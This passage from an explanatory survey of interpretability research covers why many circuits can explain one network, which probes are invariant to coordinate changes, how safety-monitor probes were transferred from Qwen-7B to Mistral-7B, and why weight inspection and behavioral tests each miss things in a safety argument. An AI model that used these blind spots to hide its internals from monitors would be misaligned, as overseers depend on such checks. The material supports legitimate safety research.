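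Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this did not narrow the choice to one in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. A small circuit can also be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily between unrelated tasks, because they consist largely of the same feed-forward blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples of it.

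Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter causal criteria that require an explanation to account for every internal state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. These criteria would exclude many small circuits, since most come with no account of the rest of the network.

One can also accept several explanations. Chen and colleagues argue that each circuit is one of many valid realizations, not the mechanism behind a task. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. This position is reasonable for the XOR network, because each of the 159 matches correctly predicts what happens when one changes the neurons it refers to. The matches conflict only if one insists on a single true algorithm. The position is less satisfactory for ruling out a behavior, because showing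 that one circuit is harmless doesn't show that the others are.

### What probes can recover

A probe is a small model that predicts a property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from a network's internal activations. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) work out which kinds of probe give results that do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

Suppose two models of the same width give the same logits on every input. Each multiplies its last hidden state by an output matrix, so U′h′ = Uh. If U and U′ have full rank and the hidden states span the whole space, we can cancel U′ and obtain

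h′ = Gh

for a single invertible matrix G. Output biases allow an additional constant shift. The last hidden states of the two models therefore contain the same information in different coordinates.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum p·h. On the second model, the weights G⁻ᵀp give the same result, so if a linear probe works on one model, there is one that works equally well on the other. A probe limited to one coordinate may work on one model and fail on the other, because G can spread the information over many coordinates.

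Lee and Kondor prove that, apart from the trivial family, the only suitable families with finitely many parameters consist of all polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes are the simplest useful case. Quadratic probes can detect properties that depend on products, such as whether two features agree in sign. A quadratic probe limited to a few products of coordinates depends on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation by 45 degrees turns h₁h₂ into (h₁² − h₂²)/2. Using a few products of weighted sums instead is compatible with any linear change of coordinates. On a task that required comparing two tokens, quadratic probes of this kind scored 17 to 20 percentage points higher than linear ones on a standard measure of classification quality.

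To transfer probes between models, Lee and Kondor discard every direction that no probe uses. If two sets of linear probes detect the same properties, the remaining spaces match exactly, even if the models have different widths. Lee and Kondor used this idea to transfer safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labeled examples for Mistral-7B.

These two models are not equivalent, so the transfer relies on an approximate version of the theory. The exact result about G applies only to the last hidden state, because two models can compute the same outputs with different earlier layers. A successful probe also shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

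### Inspecting weights and testing behavior

Inspecting a network's weights can reveal every part of it, including parts that have no effect on the function, but any claim about what the network learned has to be restricted to invariant quantities. Testing behavior avoids this problem but can't detect the parts that have no effect.

The three-layer network from the section on stacked layers is an extreme case. Its second layer makes all tokens equal, so no test of its inputs and outputs can determine even whether the third layer's score matrix is zero. An inspector who read that matrix directly might find an elaborate attention pattern in it, although the pattern never affects an output. Konda concludes that behavioral tests in a safety argument can support a claim about a model's internals only if they distinguish the weights for which the claim is true from those for which it is false.

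Interventions on activations combine the two approaches, but they can create states that no input produces. If a researcher replaced the equal tokens in the three-layer network with different ones, the third layer's scores would affect the output, though they never do when the network runs normally. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate over interventions that activate such dormant pathways in real models. Using activations from other real inputs, as Yavuz did, reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because values that are normal individually may never occur together.
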